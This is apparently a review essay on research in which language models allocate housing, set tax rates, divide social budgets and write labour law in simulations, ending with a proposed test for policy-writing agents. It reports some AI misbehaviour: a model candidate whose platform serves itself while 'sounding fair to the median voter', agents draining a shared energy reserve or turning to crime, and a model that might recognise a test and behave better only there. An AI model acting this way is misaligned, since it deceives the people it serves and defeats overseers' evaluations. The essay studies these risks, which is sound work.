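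The effect of the cause of a person's need was several to about ten times as large as that of race or gender. Models gave less money to applicants whose own choices had led to their trouble than to those who had, for example, been laid off, but in the kidney tests the same kind of responsibility rarely kept a patient from getting a kidney. Although the experiments differed, together they suggest that what an allocator can do with a resource affects whom it disadvantages, so a test with kidneys may not predict how a model divides a welfare budget.

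### Housing queues that change from run to run

An allocator can also unintentionally exclude people at random. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) asked two small models to rank real households in St. Louis by their need for scarce housing. The models compared households two at a time, and a standard algorithm combined the results into a queue. The study ran this procedure twice on the same data.

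The two queues should have been almost the same. Their rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical queues and about 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.03 for DeepSeek on young people to 0.48 for the same model on single adults. The queues were also almost unrelated to the city's vulnerability scores. Those scores have known flaws, but households can at least look up and contest the criteria behind them.

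To keep the records confidential, the team used only models with seven or eight billion parameters, which could run on its own computers. Larger models might be more consistent between runs. In a follow-up with three small models, *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) also counted contradictions, such as ranking one household above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. Llama's rankings had the fewest contradictions on all four datasets, three on housing and one on emergency patients, but Qwen's queues varied least from one run to the next. A housing office that checked only for contradictions would have picked Llama, and a family's place in the queue would have depended more on which run the office used than it would have with Qwen.

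## Taxes, social budgets and labour law written by language models

A tax schedule, a budget or a labour law changes the terms for everyone at once, whereas an allocator harms people one case at a time. In four studies, language models write such policies. None of the studies reports a death or an expulsion like those in Rehm's fishery, so the harm to look for is lost income or lost protection. Average welfare rose under the models' policies in three of the four studies, but none publishes a full account of who gained and who lost.

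### A planner that revises tax rates from results

In the LLM Economist, the simulation by Karten and colleagues, each worker chooses to work between 0 and 100 hours a week. A program draws each worker's fixed skill, which determines its hourly earnings, from a distribution fitted to US census data. The program also gives each worker a persona, such as a retail clerk who lives from one payday to the next or an entrepreneur who sees high taxes as a punishment for success.

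The planner, another language model, sets a marginal tax rate for each of seven income brackets. Each rate applies only to the part of a worker's income inside that bracket. The program divides the revenue equally among the workers. The rates stay fixed for a "tax year" of 128 steps while workers adjust their hours. At the end of the year, the planner receives the change in welfare and the best set of rates so far, and it can move each rate by up to 20 percentage points. Its prompt includes instructions to try varied rates early and settle on the best set later.

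The long tax year matters because a planner that revises too soon judges a tax before workers have reacted to it. The planner reached 62 per cent of the optimal welfare with tax years of eight steps and 90 per cent with tax years of 128 steps. The instruction to settle down matters about as much, since removing it lowered welfare from 85 to 63 per cent of the optimum.

The planner's objective divides each worker's well-being by its pre-tax income, so the planner can raise its score with a tax that leaves a worker poorer and worse off. Suppose a worker has a well-being of 60 and an income of 100, and so adds 0.6 to the score. A higher tax leads the worker to cut its hours, which lowers its well-being to 40 and its income to 50. It now adds 0.8. Karten and colleagues do not report whether this happened.

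### How close the planner came to the Saez benchmark

The economist Emmanuel Saez published a formula in 2001 for the best tax rate at each level of income. Raising a rate brings in revenue that everyone shares, takes money from the people who pay it, and discourages some of them from working. The best rate is the one at which a further small increase would do as much harm as good. At income $z$ it is

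$$T'(z) = \frac{1 - G(z)}{1 - G(z) + a(z)\,e}.$$

Here $G$ is the value that society places on an extra dollar for people who earn more than $z$, compared with an extra dollar for the average person. The elasticity $e$ measures how strongly people's earnings respond to tax. It is 0.4 if they earn 4 per cent more when they can keep 10 per cent more of each extra dollar. The number $a$ describes how incomes are spread. For the top bracket, it is the average income in the bracket divided by the difference between that average and the bracket's threshold.

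Suppose the top bracket starts at $200,000 and people in it earn $600,000 on average, so that $a$ is 600/400, or 1.5. If $G$ and $e$ are both 0.4, the best top rate is 50 per cent. If people react half as strongly, it rises to 67 per cent. If society instead values an extra dollar for top earners at 80 cents rather than 40, the best rate drops to 25 per cent.

The formula therefore assigns a value to the losers' losses before anyone pays the tax. But it uses averages at each income level, so it cannot distinguish a worker who can easily absorb a tax rise from one with the same income who cannot.

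In the main test, the planner's schedule raised welfare by 93 per cent over the US federal rates for 2024, while the Saez benchmark raised it by 114 per cent. The benchmark also did better in a simpler test with three brackets. Karten and colleagues put the planner within 10 to 35 per cent of the benchmark across the two tests. That is a good result for a small model with eight billion parameters that learned only from a written record of its earlier attempts. In another comparison, GPT-4o reached 98 per cent of the maximum welfare and the small model 90 per cent. The paper's abstract describes the planner as improving on Saez solutions, but neither the main test nor the three-bracket test supports that.

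Karten and colleagues built the benchmark for the seven-bracket test from the planner's own schedule. They tried changes around that schedule and kept the best result, because Saez's formula ignores how changing the rate in one bracket affects behaviour in the others. The benchmark could therefore hardly come out worse than the planner. The gap between the two shows how much a local search could still improve the planner's schedule, and a quite different schedule might beat both.

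Much of the 93 per cent gain may also reflect contentment with taxes rather than higher income. Workers in that test incur a well-being penalty when they disapprove of their taxes, and a schedule one bracket away from the one they want is enough to halve their well-being. A planner could therefore double a discontented worker's well-being without raising its income. The final schedule removed almost the whole penalty for one worker whose progress the paper follows. Karten and colleagues do not report how much of the total gain came from contentment and how much from income.

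### TaxAgent and a benchmark that taxed low earners most

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *TaxAgent*, report a clearer advantage for the language model. Their simulation has 50 households and runs for 120 months. Each month every household decides how willing it is to work and what share of its money to spend, and wages, prices and interest rates respond. The planner again sets seven tax rates, and the revenue goes back to everyone equally. The score is average wealth multiplied by equality of wealth, which is measured from the Gini coefficient.

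For the first 40 months, the planner did no better than the US federal rates or the team's Saez schedule. It overtook both between months 40 and 80 and kept its lead. Two other models did about as well in the same role, although GPT-4o did slightly worse after month 100. Unemployment stayed between 2 and 5 per cent, compared with more than 10 per cent in a version with no taxes. Inflation was steady but high, at about 8 per cent, and the Saez schedule controlled it better.

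The planner's win over the US rates is more informative than its win over the Saez schedule, which may have been a faulty benchmark. The simulated Saez schedule taxed low earners at higher rates than high earners, which Wang, Fang and colleagues give as a reason for its poor long-term results. The formula printed in their appendix may explain those rates, if the simulation used it. It uses $G$ for the cumulative distribution of income, which rises from 0 for the lowest earners to 1 for the highest, rather than for the value of an extra dollar. If nobody reacted to taxes, the printed formula would tax the lowest earners at 100 per cent and the highest at nothing, whereas the version above would give everyone the same rate.

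### Who lost under the new taxes

Neither team publishes gains and losses for individual workers. Karten and colleagues report that their planner's schedule moved roughly 15 per cent of workers into lower brackets of after-tax income, which they present as evidence of redistribution. This is the closest figure to a count of losers, but it does not show who these workers were, how much they lost, or whether some had chosen to work less.

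The planner could not have found out either, because it sees histograms of income and well-being, which show how many workers are at each level but not which ones. If a tax change made one worker poor and lifted another out of poverty, the histograms could stay the same.

TaxAgent's planner had much better information, because its prompt listed last month's income and wealth for all 50 households. In the example that Wang, Fang and colleagues print, the planner had recently raised six of the seven rates, including the top one from 37 to 45 per cent, and left the lowest at 10. By a rough calculation from the incomes in that prompt, the higher rates would pay for an extra rebate of about $735 a month per household if nobody changed how much they worked. Thirty-three households would gain, and the other 17, all earning more than $18,000 a month, would lose. The top earner would lose about $4,200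 out of $80,000.

None of those losses looks like hardship. But by the same calculation, the household with the largest savings, about $294,000, would receive the full $735, because it earned nothing that month and so paid no tax. An income tax can benefit wealthy households in this way whenever a planner treats low income as a sign of need.

The planner could have worked this out, but it was instructed to return seven numbers and not to show its reasoning, so the study doesn't show whether it foresaw who would lose. The prompt also didn't include how each household had fared in earlier months, so the planner could not see that one of them was getting steadily poorer.

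Only one individual in either study appears to lose out, and this happens when the workers elect their planner. Karten and colleagues ran a small society of three workers in which two kept voting each other into office. Those two had a well-being of about 8,000 each, while the third's was about 25 per cent lower, a result the paper calls a "tyranny of the masses". Any loss that the taxes caused the third worker would presumably be collateral harm, but the gap alone doesn't show that they caused one. The third worker may have had less skill to begin with, and there is no matching run with an unelected planner to show what it would have earned.

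An example of one candidate's platform gives clearer evidence of intent. Before each vote, candidates published a tax schedule and their reasoning. In the example, the candidate, apparently a company founder, plans tax cuts for middle incomes and start-ups and notes that this "keeps my reinvestment margin high while sounding fair to the median voter". An agent that can write this can predict how a tax will affect different groups, and this one used its prediction to win votes.

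Elections had a different effect among a hundred workers, where the planner changed almost every year. Welfare jumped when a good tax schedule came in and drifted under a bad one. Frequent turnover may protect a minority from permanent exploitation, but these workers still had to live through the years with bad schedules.

### Dividing the social budgets of Spain and Germany

A budget can harm people just by giving less money to the areas that serve them, even if no one's behaviour changes. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide a national social budget among twelve areas and 72 sub-categories. The prompt gave the budget, $390 billion for Spain and $1.2 trillion for Germany, and described each country's main problems. Each model did the task six times per country, for 48 budgets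 in all.

The first two columns of figures below compare the models' average for Spain with approximate actual spending in Europe. The German averages for pensions and housing were slightly lower, at 14.1 and 8.2 per cent. The last two columns show how the same money divides among these five areas alone.

| Area | Actual share of social spending | Models' share | Actual share of the five areas | Models' share of the five areas |
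|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions and older people | 42.5% | 15.3% | 49% | 26% |
| Health | 27.5% | 18.6% | 32% | 31% |
| Family and children | 9% | 5.9% | 10% | 10% |
| Employment | 5.5% | 11.2% | 6% | 19% |
| Housing | 2% | 8.7% | 2% | 15% |

The last two columns matter because the models had to fund more areas from a budget of the same size. These five areas and disability make up more than 90 per cent of actual social spending. The models also had to fund education, justice, the environment and migration, and they gave about 40 per cent of their budget to areas outside the table. After adjusting for this, the shortfalls in health and family spending almost disappear, but the models still give pensions about half their usual share and spend far more on housing and employment.

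Pensioners would lose the most. If Spain adopted the average budget and cut every pension in proportion, someone who now receives €1,000 a month would get about €360. Under GPT-4o's budget, which gave pensions only 7.9 per cent, the same person would get less than €190. Claude's budget gave pensions the largest share, 25.6 per cent, but that person would still get only about €600. Patients and families would lose too, though much of their loss would come from the longer list of areas.

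Young people looking for work would probably gain, because employment received about twice its actual share. Employment is the nearest category to youth unemployment, for which the study has no separate figure. Youth unemployment appears only in the Spanish prompt, where it is described as affecting about 28 per cent of young people. Tenants and homeless people would benefit from a housing budget four times the present size.

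A budget that departs from current spending is not necessarily wrong. Today's shares reflect decades of past promises, and a government could reasonably decide that it spends too little on housing. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán had expected the models to neglect housing but found the opposite. They argue that models reflect what the public talks about, and that housing crises attract more discussion than pension commitments.

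People plan for pensions over a working lifetime and cannot easily replace the income at 75. A government moving money from pensions to housing would normally do so slowly and protect those who have already retired. The prompt requested a complete budget but did not include the current one, so it gave the models no reason to consider a transition. Supplying the current shares and requesting changes to them would show whether the models still cut pensions when the cut is explicit. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán suggest adding such data to the prompt in future work.

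The study also cites as evidence of neglect that spending on small programmes, such as those for unaccompanied migrant children or the integration of ethnic minorities, never consistently exceeded 1 per cent of the budget. However, an even split across the 72 sub-categories would give each only 1.4 per cent, and the study has no actual figures for these programmes to compare with. The models may have underfunded these programmes, but the percentages are not enough to show that they did.

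Some people's outcomes would also depend on chance, as they did in the housing queues of the previous section. In its answers to the same question, DeepSeek allocated anywhere from 7 to 24 per cent of the budget for Spain to health, a difference of about $66 billion. GPT-4o and DeepSeek also each proposed almost the same split for both countries, despite the countries' different problems. All four models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may have more accurate information about the actual budgets.

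### Labour law that grows out of lawsuits

The models in these tax and budget studies wrote their policies without hearing from anyone affected. *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the governed a way to complain. Its simulated town has one company and three workers, and each acts twice a month for four months. The company tries to maximise profit and can lower wages, demand overtime or spend less on safety, even when this is illegal. The workers can do their jobs, negotiate, sue, strike or sabotage equipment. One model, DeepSeek-Chat, plays everyone and runs the court and the legislature.

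A law typically begins with a lawsuit that fails. Suppose the town has no laws and the company stops paying for safety equipment. A worker sues, but the judge must rule for the company because no law forbids what it did. At the end of the month, the legislator receives a summary of all the lawsuits, counts the violations, looks for cases that no law covers, and may create a rule with a penalty. If the company breaks that rule more than four or five times in a month, the legislator is supposed to treat the penalty as too low and raise it.

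The company also adapts by looking for new ways to save money when a law blocks the old ones. In some runs that started with a minimum wage of 30 an hour, it offered 29.5 to see whether anyone would object, and went back to 30 when the workers sued.

Workers' welfare averaged 58.8 points when the town had no legal system, 67.5 when laws could evolve from nothing, and 74.7 when the town started with a few basic protections. Welfare was also steadier with laws than without. These results are encouraging, but each setting had only six runs and welfare varied a good deal between them, so the nine-point difference between no law and laws evolved from nothing could be partly luck.

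The town without law did slightly better at first, because workers won concessions by striking and damaging property. The company then offered individual workers bonuses to break up the protests. It tried this eight times in six runs, and seven times at most one worker kept protesting. Workers who accepted a bonus gained while the others lost the protection of acting together, a difference that an average over three workers does not show.

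The legislator could not have prevented harm even if it had foreseen it, because its instructions limited it to problems in the lawsuit summary and excluded hypothetical ones. This avoids needless laws, but it also means that the law can change only after someone suffers harm and sues, and that workers who never sue have no influence on it.

The simulation also cannot show job losses, the side effect that people most often fear from labour law. A higher minimum wage might lead a company to dismiss its least productive worker, but the company's prompt forbade it to fire anyone, so the average of 74.7 cannot include any harm from lost jobs. The study does not report the company's finances alongside workers' welfare either, so a law that ruined the employer could still look like a success after four months.

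### When courts and legislatures take sides

In further runs, Wang, Chen and colleagues told the court and the legislature to favour either the company or the workers. They also tested workers who did not trust the law, and corruption, in which rulings and laws that favoured workers had a 70 per cent chance of being reversed. The three workers have 24 turns in total in each run, and the table gives averages per run.

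| Setting | Lawsuits by workers | Lawsuits by the company | Turns of normal work | Protests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral institutions | 7.0 | 0.8 | 13.0 | 5.7 |
| Pro-worker institutions | 12.8 | 0.2 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Pro-company institutions | 3.0 | 6.8 | 19.4 | 2.0 |
| Corrupt institutions | 3.7 | 4.3 | 15.0 | 5.7 |
| Workers distrust the law | 0.0 | 4.8 | 8.8 | 5.4 |

Workers' welfare rose faster when institutions favoured workers than when they favoured the company. Workers fared worse under a corrupt system than under an honest one that also started without laws, and the company used the corruption to lengthen hours and cut spending on safety. The experimenters imposed the bias and the corruption, so these results show the effects of such institutions but don't show which side a language model would favour by itself.

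The town looked calmest when its institutions favoured the company. Workers then protested least, sued less than half as often as under neutral institutions, and spent most of their turns working. Anyone judging by the number of disputes would have thought this the best-run of the five towns. Near-unanimous voting in Emergence World raised a similar problem, since a lack of dissent can mean that people are content or that they have given up.

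Fewer lawsuits also leave the legislator with less information. If biased courts teach workers not to sue, the monthly summary contains fewer of their complaints, and the legislator finds fewer gaps to close. When workers distrusted the law, every case in the summary came from the company. A legislator that followed its instructions would then learn only about the employer's problems, and could make the law more one-sided without being biased itself.

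Under one rule, workers paid $200 to file a lawsuit, and the program counted them as absent from work. Their average welfare fell from 74.7 to 69.6. Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that the cost put workers off suing, but workers filed slightly more lawsuits with the charge (5.8 per run) than without it (5.5). The fees and lost wages may have lowered welfare directly, and a legislature that checked only whether people still used the courts would have missed that harm.

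### Whether a small group's loss would show

A policy can ruin somebody while raising the average, and most of the scores in these studies would still improve. Suppose 50 households have $100 each, and a new tax leaves 49 of them with $110 and one with nothing. TaxAgent's score, equality times average wealth, rises from 100 to about 106, because one household in 50 losing everything barely changes the Gini coefficient, and the other households' gains more than offset that change.

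The welfare index in *Law in Silico*, which combines wages, hours, cash and safety spending, can similarly hide serious harm even to a single worker. Each worker starts with 2,000 in cash and needs 1,500 a month to live. Losing the entire 2,000 would lower the index by only about three points out of 100, although the workers are told in their prompt that they cannot survive if they run out of money. Averaging the index across workers can hide more harm. A mean of 67.5 could describe three workers who are all doing fairly well, or two at 85 and one at 32.5.

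The budget study measures money by category and does not simulate people, so it can reveal a group's loss only if that group has its own category. Pensioners have one, so the study can detect a loss to them as a group. It would not show that a budget had protected most pensioners but abandoned those who needed long-term care at home, unless someone examined the sub-categories and knew what each programme currently spends.

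A small group of people made worse off by a policy would be easiest to identify in the two tax simulations, because they calculate an outcome for every worker or household. In the LLM Economist, each worker also keeps the same skill for the whole run, so researchers could compare the same hundred workers, one by one, under the old and new tax schedules. Karten and colleagues already ran workers under both the US rates and the planner's, but they published totals rather than individual results. *Law in Silico* could also report each of its three workers separately, though three are too few to show which kinds of people a law tends to harm.

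## How to test an agent's policy-writing before it administers a real system

Comparing how each person fares with and without a policy could also be the basis of an entrance test for a governing agent. The agent would write a rule for a simulated world and predict who gains and who loses. A tester would then run the rule and check the prediction. The full test is a proposal. Published studies have carried out several of its steps separately, but none discussed so far has combined them.

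| Step | What published studies have done | What the proposal adds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes a rule that a program enforces | Rehm's fishery laws | The tester fixes the rule's purpose, and a minimum for everyone, beforehand |
| The agent predicts who gains and loses | Models have forecast the effects of policies they did not write | The agent forecasts the effects of its own rule on each person |
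| The rule runs beside a no-rule world from the same seeds | Rehm's fishery | A third world runs a simple rule written by a person |
| The tester triggers the conditional clauses | Rehm, for one removal clause | Every clause, alone and in combination |
| The tester compares the harm with the least harm possible | A planner calculation for a shared energy reserve | The same calculation for rules the agent could have written |

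### Write the rule, then predict who loses

Suppose 20 households live on weekly food vouchers from a fund that holds 9,000. Each household needs 8 vouchers a week, and unused vouchers expire. The tester gives the agent a purpose, which is to make the fund last 52 weeks, and a minimum of 8 vouchers a week for every household. Fixing the purpose beforehand settles which harms will count as collateral. The agent then submits this rule:

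```python
def weekly_vouchers(world):
    for h in world.households:
        h.vouchers = 10
        if world.fund < 5000 and h.hours_worked < 10:
            h.vouchers = 4
    return world
```

A rule in code takes effect exactly as written, while a rule in ordinary language needs someone to interpret it. Rehm argues that any layer of translation between a proposal and its enforcement will lose or distort the proposals it was not built to handle. But officials apply real statutes with discretion, and a test in code cannot show how they would use that discretion.

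Before any run, the agent files a forecast that it cannot change. For each household, it gives two probabilities of falling below the minimum, one with the rule and one without, because some households might go hungry anyway. The tester then doesn't have to infer from debates and voting reasons whether the agent foresaw harm. An agent could hide that it foresaw harm by forecasting none, but it would then fail the test because of poor foresight.

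The tester runs the simulation with the agent's rule and again with no rule, using the same random seeds. A third run uses a simple rule written by a person, which sets a higher bar than no rule. In the job-allocation benchmark by Shi and colleagues, one mechanical rule outscored all 20 models, which testers would have missed if they had compared the models only with doing nothing.

Over $N$ runs of each world, the harm to household $i$ is

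$$\hat h_i = \frac{d_i(\text{rule}) - d_i(\text{no rule})}{N},$$

where $d_i$ counts the runs in which that household falls below the minimum for any reason, including expulsion. If household 14 falls short in 30 of 100 runs with the rule and in 10 of 100 without it, the rule adds 20 percentage points to its risk.

The Brier score is a standard way to grade forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for harm, 0 for none), so lower is better, but a forecast can score well and still miss a victim. Suppose a rule harms one of 20 households. An agent that forecast no harm to anyone scores 0.05. Another agent that gave a 50 per cent risk to the victim and to two unharmed households scores 0.0375, only slightly better, although only its forecast could have led anyone to protect the victim. The tester should also report how many of the harmed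 households the agent identified as at risk and how many false alarms it raised.

The agent's forecast also affects how to respond to a harmful rule. If the agent predicted who would be harmed and enacted the rule anyway, it needs a different objective or a firm limit on what its rules may do. If it overlooked them, it needs better information or a better way to preview a rule's effects.

### Trigger every clause

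The voucher rule achieves its purpose. It gives out 200 vouchers a week for 21 weeks, until the fund drops to 4,800. If eight households work fewer than ten hours a week, the weekly total then falls to 152, and the fund lasts the year with 88 vouchers left over. But from week 22, those eight households get half of what they need, and they might include people who are ill or looking after small children. A 20-week trial would miss this harm because all 20 households would still be well fed when it ended.

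This is a milder form of the deferred removal in Rehm's fishery. Rehm exposed that clause by changing its threshold, and the proposed test does the same for every clause. The tester lists each condition in the rule and builds worlds where it is true, where it is false, and where it is exactly on the boundary. The voucher rule has two conditions, which give four combinations, and only one of them cuts anyone's food. A rule with ten independent conditions has 1,024 combinations, so the tester would have to test only a sample.

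Forcing a clause to trigger shows what it does but not how likely it is to trigger. A clause that applies when a fund drops below 5,000 matters little if the fund never falls that low. The ordinary runs show how often the clause triggers, and a fair report includes both its effect and its likelihood.

The agent could then revise its rule once after seeing the results. The fishery's automatic check also allowed repairs, but not for harm done by removal. The tester should score the revised rule on new seeds, so that the agent cannot pass by fitting its rule to the runs it has seen.

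### Keep the dead in the calculation

A Gini coefficient that covers only survivors can even turn a failing society into a passing one. Take four villagers with holdings of 1, 1, 10 and 10. Their Gini coefficient is

$$G = \frac{72}{2 \times 4 \times 22} \approx 0.41.$$

If the two poorest agents die, the Gini coefficient is 0 when the calculation counts only the two survivors, who hold 10 each, and 0.5 when it also counts the dead as holding zero.

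Akkil and colleagues treat a coefficient below 0.40, together with enough voluntary transfers between agents, as a sign of a well-functioning, redistributive economy. The village narrowly misses the inequality threshold while everyone is alive and meets it after two deaths. The researchers also exclude towns where everyone died, since the coefficient is meaningless without survivors. That is reasonable for a single town, but an average over many towns would then leave out the worst ones.

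The remedy is a fixed roster that keeps everyone present at the start in every calculation, even if they starved, left or lost their membership. Intact survival doesn't meet this requirement because it omits removals. A report on a rule should give the number of people below the minimum, how far below it they fell and for how long.

### How many clean runs are enough

A few runs without a death are weak evidence that a rule is safe. If a rule causes a death in 5 per cent of runs, the chance that five runs in a row are clean is

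$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77.$$

A tester who stopped after five runs would pass this rule 77 per cent of the time. To rule out a death rate of $p$ or higher with 95 per cent confidence, the tester needs $n$ clean runs, where

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

Ruling out a collateral harm rate of 5 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence takes 59 independent test runs with no collateral harm, and ruling out a rate of 1 per cent or more takes 299. Five such runs rule out only rates above about 45 per cent.

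These figures assume that nobody dies without the rule. If deaths already occur in 5 per cent of no-rule runs and the rule doubles that rate, the tester needs roughly 430 runs of each world for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase at the usual significance level. Matching seeds can reduce the number of runs needed if the two worlds stay similar for long enough.

Researchers disagree about how much seeds help. Rehm treats runs with the same seed as pairs, but Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, treat them as unpaired because the runs are sampled independently even when they share a seed label. Planning for unpaired runs is safer. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also count each run as one observation, however many agents it contains, because all the agents in a run depend on the same reserve. Similarly, twenty households that share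 one voucher fund provide a single test of the rule.

Small samples can reveal large effects. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each condition ten times, and every run under scarcity drained the reserve further than any run at the break-even point. If scarcity made no difference, a split this complete would occur about once in 185,000 experiments. But if a new rule caused a death in 5 per cent of runs, a test of ten runs would show no deaths 60 per cent of the time.

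Studies stop at five or ten runs partly because the simulations take so much computing power. Rehm recommends a new simulation environment for follow-up work because GovSim has this problem. A tester could first run a rule thousands of times on simple scripted households, which need almost no computing power, and then use language models in a smaller second round. Scripted households would expose the fault in the voucher rule at once, but they would not invent new ways around it as language models might.

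### Whether a harmless policy existed

Harm that no policy could have prevented should not count against an agent in the same way as harm that a better rule would have avoided. Telling the two kinds apart requires a calculation, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues show how to do it.

Four agents in their study share an energy reserve. Each needs 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and has a daytime surplus of 7.25, so together they need another 11 kWh per round from the reserve. With $S$ kWh in store and a capacity of $K$, the reserve renews itself by

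$$rS\left(1 - \frac{S}{K}\right)$$

per round. Renewal is fastest when the reserve is half full, at $rK/4$. The study varies $r$, so that peak renewal is above, equal to or below what the agents need. Every agent's instructions are to maintain its own electricity supply for as long as the run lasts. The agents cannot communicate or make rules.

The table shows how far the reserve fell below its half-full level, as a proportion of that level averaged over 24 rounds.

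| Peak renewal (need: 11 kWh) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Grok 4.3 | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11.00 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.00 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 | 0 |
| 9.17 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 | 0 |

The planner in the last column is an optimisation program, not a language model. It chooses the single plan for all four agents that gives the group the best service over time. The plan sets what share of their surplus the agents contribute, how much flexible demand they switch off and how much they request from the reserve. Under this plan the reserve never fell below half, so the depletion was avoidable.

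The agents had to give up only a little to preserve the reserve. In the harshest condition, they needed 1.83 kWh more than the reserve could renew, or 0.46 kWh each. If wear on the reserve is ignored, they could have closed the gap by each giving up less than 5 per cent of their nightly demand. Instead, they emptied the reserve in 29 of the 30 runs with low reasoning effort, and more than nine-tenths of the electricity they had to take from the grid was taken in the second half of the run. More reasoning greatly reduced the depletion for Gemini but not for the other two models.

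The same approach can grade a rule. If $D$ is the number of people who fall below the minimum and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rules the agent could have written, then

$$\text{avoidable harm} = D(\text{agent's rule}) - \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} D(r).$$

In the voucher town, giving every household 8 vouchers a week would use 8,320 over the year, less than the 9,000 in the fund. The least possible harm is therefore zero, and the hunger in all eight households was avoidable.

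The calculation also separates cases that look alike in a count of deaths. In Rehm's fatal lake, one death is unavoidable without outside resources. In the tight version, the supply averages 35 units a round over the whole game, exactly what five agents need, so a perfect plan could have fed everyone, but almost no community managed it.

Finding one harmless policy proves that the harm was avoidable, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it was unavoidable, because the search may have missed one. The energy planner, for example, considered only plans whose proportions stay constant. To prove that a harm was unavoidable, a tester needs a limit that no policy can break, such as the largest total catch the fatal lake can yield.

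The planner also had more power than a lawmaker, since it decided what every agent did, while people respond to a law in their own interest. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore also calculated what happens when each agent acts in its own interest and discounts later service by a factor $\gamma$ per round. At $\gamma = 0.95$, where service ten rounds ahead counts for 60 per cent of service today, self-interested agents preserve the reserve. At 0.90, where it counts for 35 per cent, they drain it about as badly as the language models did. Self-interest alone was therefore not enough to cause the depletion. The study did not test whether a law would have prevented it. A fair benchmark for a governing agent would search only the rules that agent had the power and information to write.

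### Benchmarks of forecasting and calculation

Several recent benchmarks test parts of the forecasting step, but with policies the model did not write. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) uses five policy changes in a fact-checking system on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Models receive the policy text and up to 90 days of earlier data, and forecast whether four kinds of activity will rise, fall or stay stable over two periods. Twelve people who know the system answer the same 40 questions.

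The correct answers come from comparing what happened after each policy with what a statistical model, fitted to data from before the policy, estimates would have happened without it. A difference of more than 20 per cent counts as a rise or fall. This applies the no-policy comparison to real events, but the 40 questions come from only five policies, and a forecaster who always predicted a rise would get 16 right. The questions are also about total activity, not which users lost out.

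*HouseholdBench* (2026) comes closer to testing forecasts for each person. In one of its tasks, a model reads about a survey respondent's finances, job, age and education, then predicts how that person expects a change in welfare benefits, unemployment benefits, payroll tax or income tax to affect their household, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. These are respondents' expectations, and people can misjudge how a tax change will affect them.

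People may also change their behaviour in response to a policy. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?*, built a specialised model to predict which of China's flexible workers will enrol in a pension. They argue that statistical methods can be unreliable for hypothetical policies and that pilot programmes are expensive. Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, had a language model choose policy actions in six standard economic models. They judge each action by its simulated consequences, because a policy can sound reasonable and still have bad effects. An economy-wide score would still not show which households became worse off.

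*TaxCalcBench* (2025) tested calculation by having four models from 2025 work out US tax returns and checking the results against an ordinary tax program. A governing agent can call such a program itself, so arithmetic skill matters less than knowing when to use the program. The program can show what a new tax would cost each household if nobody changed their behaviour, so the agent's forecast is more valuable for what the program leaves out, such as who will work less or fail to claim what they are owed.

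### Roles, simulated deaths and the wording of prompts

An agent in a simulation may only be role-playing. Each agent in Emergence World had an assigned role, such as conflict mediator or resource strategist. In September 2026, Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* raised the question of whether the agents that turned to crime there would do the same outside the simulation.

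However, an agent that administers a real system also has a role, because its operator writes one into the prompt. A tester can use that same prompt and then repeat the test with a neutral one. If the harm disappears, the operator has found a cause that is easy to fix. A model that recognises the test and drafts more carefully than usual is harder to deal with, because it may pass and still write harmful rules in the real system. The tester should therefore also test each real rule in the same way before it takes effect, whatever the agent scored on the initial test.

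Another objection is that nobody in the simulation really dies. This seriously limits conclusions about a model's values, since a model might care about real people but not about characters in a game. It matters less for conclusions about competence. The voucher rule leaves eight households short whether or not its author cared about them, and an agent that fails to predict this in a town of 20 gives no reason to expect it to do better in a city. Testers can also replace death with a late payment or a lost clinic place, which are closer to the stakes of the decisions an agent is more likely to face.

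Results also depend heavily on the wording of prompts. Rehm added notes to ballots, and the effects of five of these notes on self-removal differed by almost 90 percentage points in the fatal lake but by no more than 9 in the abundant one. An operator who tested a prompt only when resources were abundant could conclude that its wording hardly matters. The tester should therefore treat the prompt as part of the system, run reworded versions under scarcity and report the worst result along with the average. If the operator later changes the prompt, the old result no longer applies.

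The most serious objection concerns the simulated people. In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) point out that language models tend to stereotype groups, and that nobody can check a forecast of an untried policy against real results. The Weibo benchmark avoids the second problem only by relying on another model's estimate. Luo and colleagues argue that even the historical record is a poor standard for marginalised groups, because discriminatory policies helped produce it.

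A test on simulated people can expose a rule that fails to achieve its own purpose, as the voucher rule does, because that fault follows from the rule's text and arithmetic. The test cannot show that a rule is safe for real people, who may not know that they qualify or may be afraid to apply. A rule that passes should next go to a small, reversible trial with volunteers.

### Three preconditions for using simulations in policy

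At a workshop in Barcelona in April 2026, Luo and colleagues presented three preconditions for any use of simulated societies to inform policy. These would also apply to a test used to decide whether an agent may govern.

Testers should not treat simulations of marginalised populations as neutral technical outputs. They should give little weight to a simulation meant to predict behaviour by race, income, immigration status or disability unless its developers have checked it against what the affected communities report, calibrated it with those communities' participation and disclosed what it cannot capture. If the developers have not done this, the policy record should state prominently that the results do not apply to those groups.

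This conflicts with scoring a rule person by person, because a tester who never breaks results down cannot find the people the rule harms. The two are compatible if testers break results down only to look for harm. They would then investigate any simulated loss to disabled people, and would keep looking for harm even if the simulation showed no such loss.

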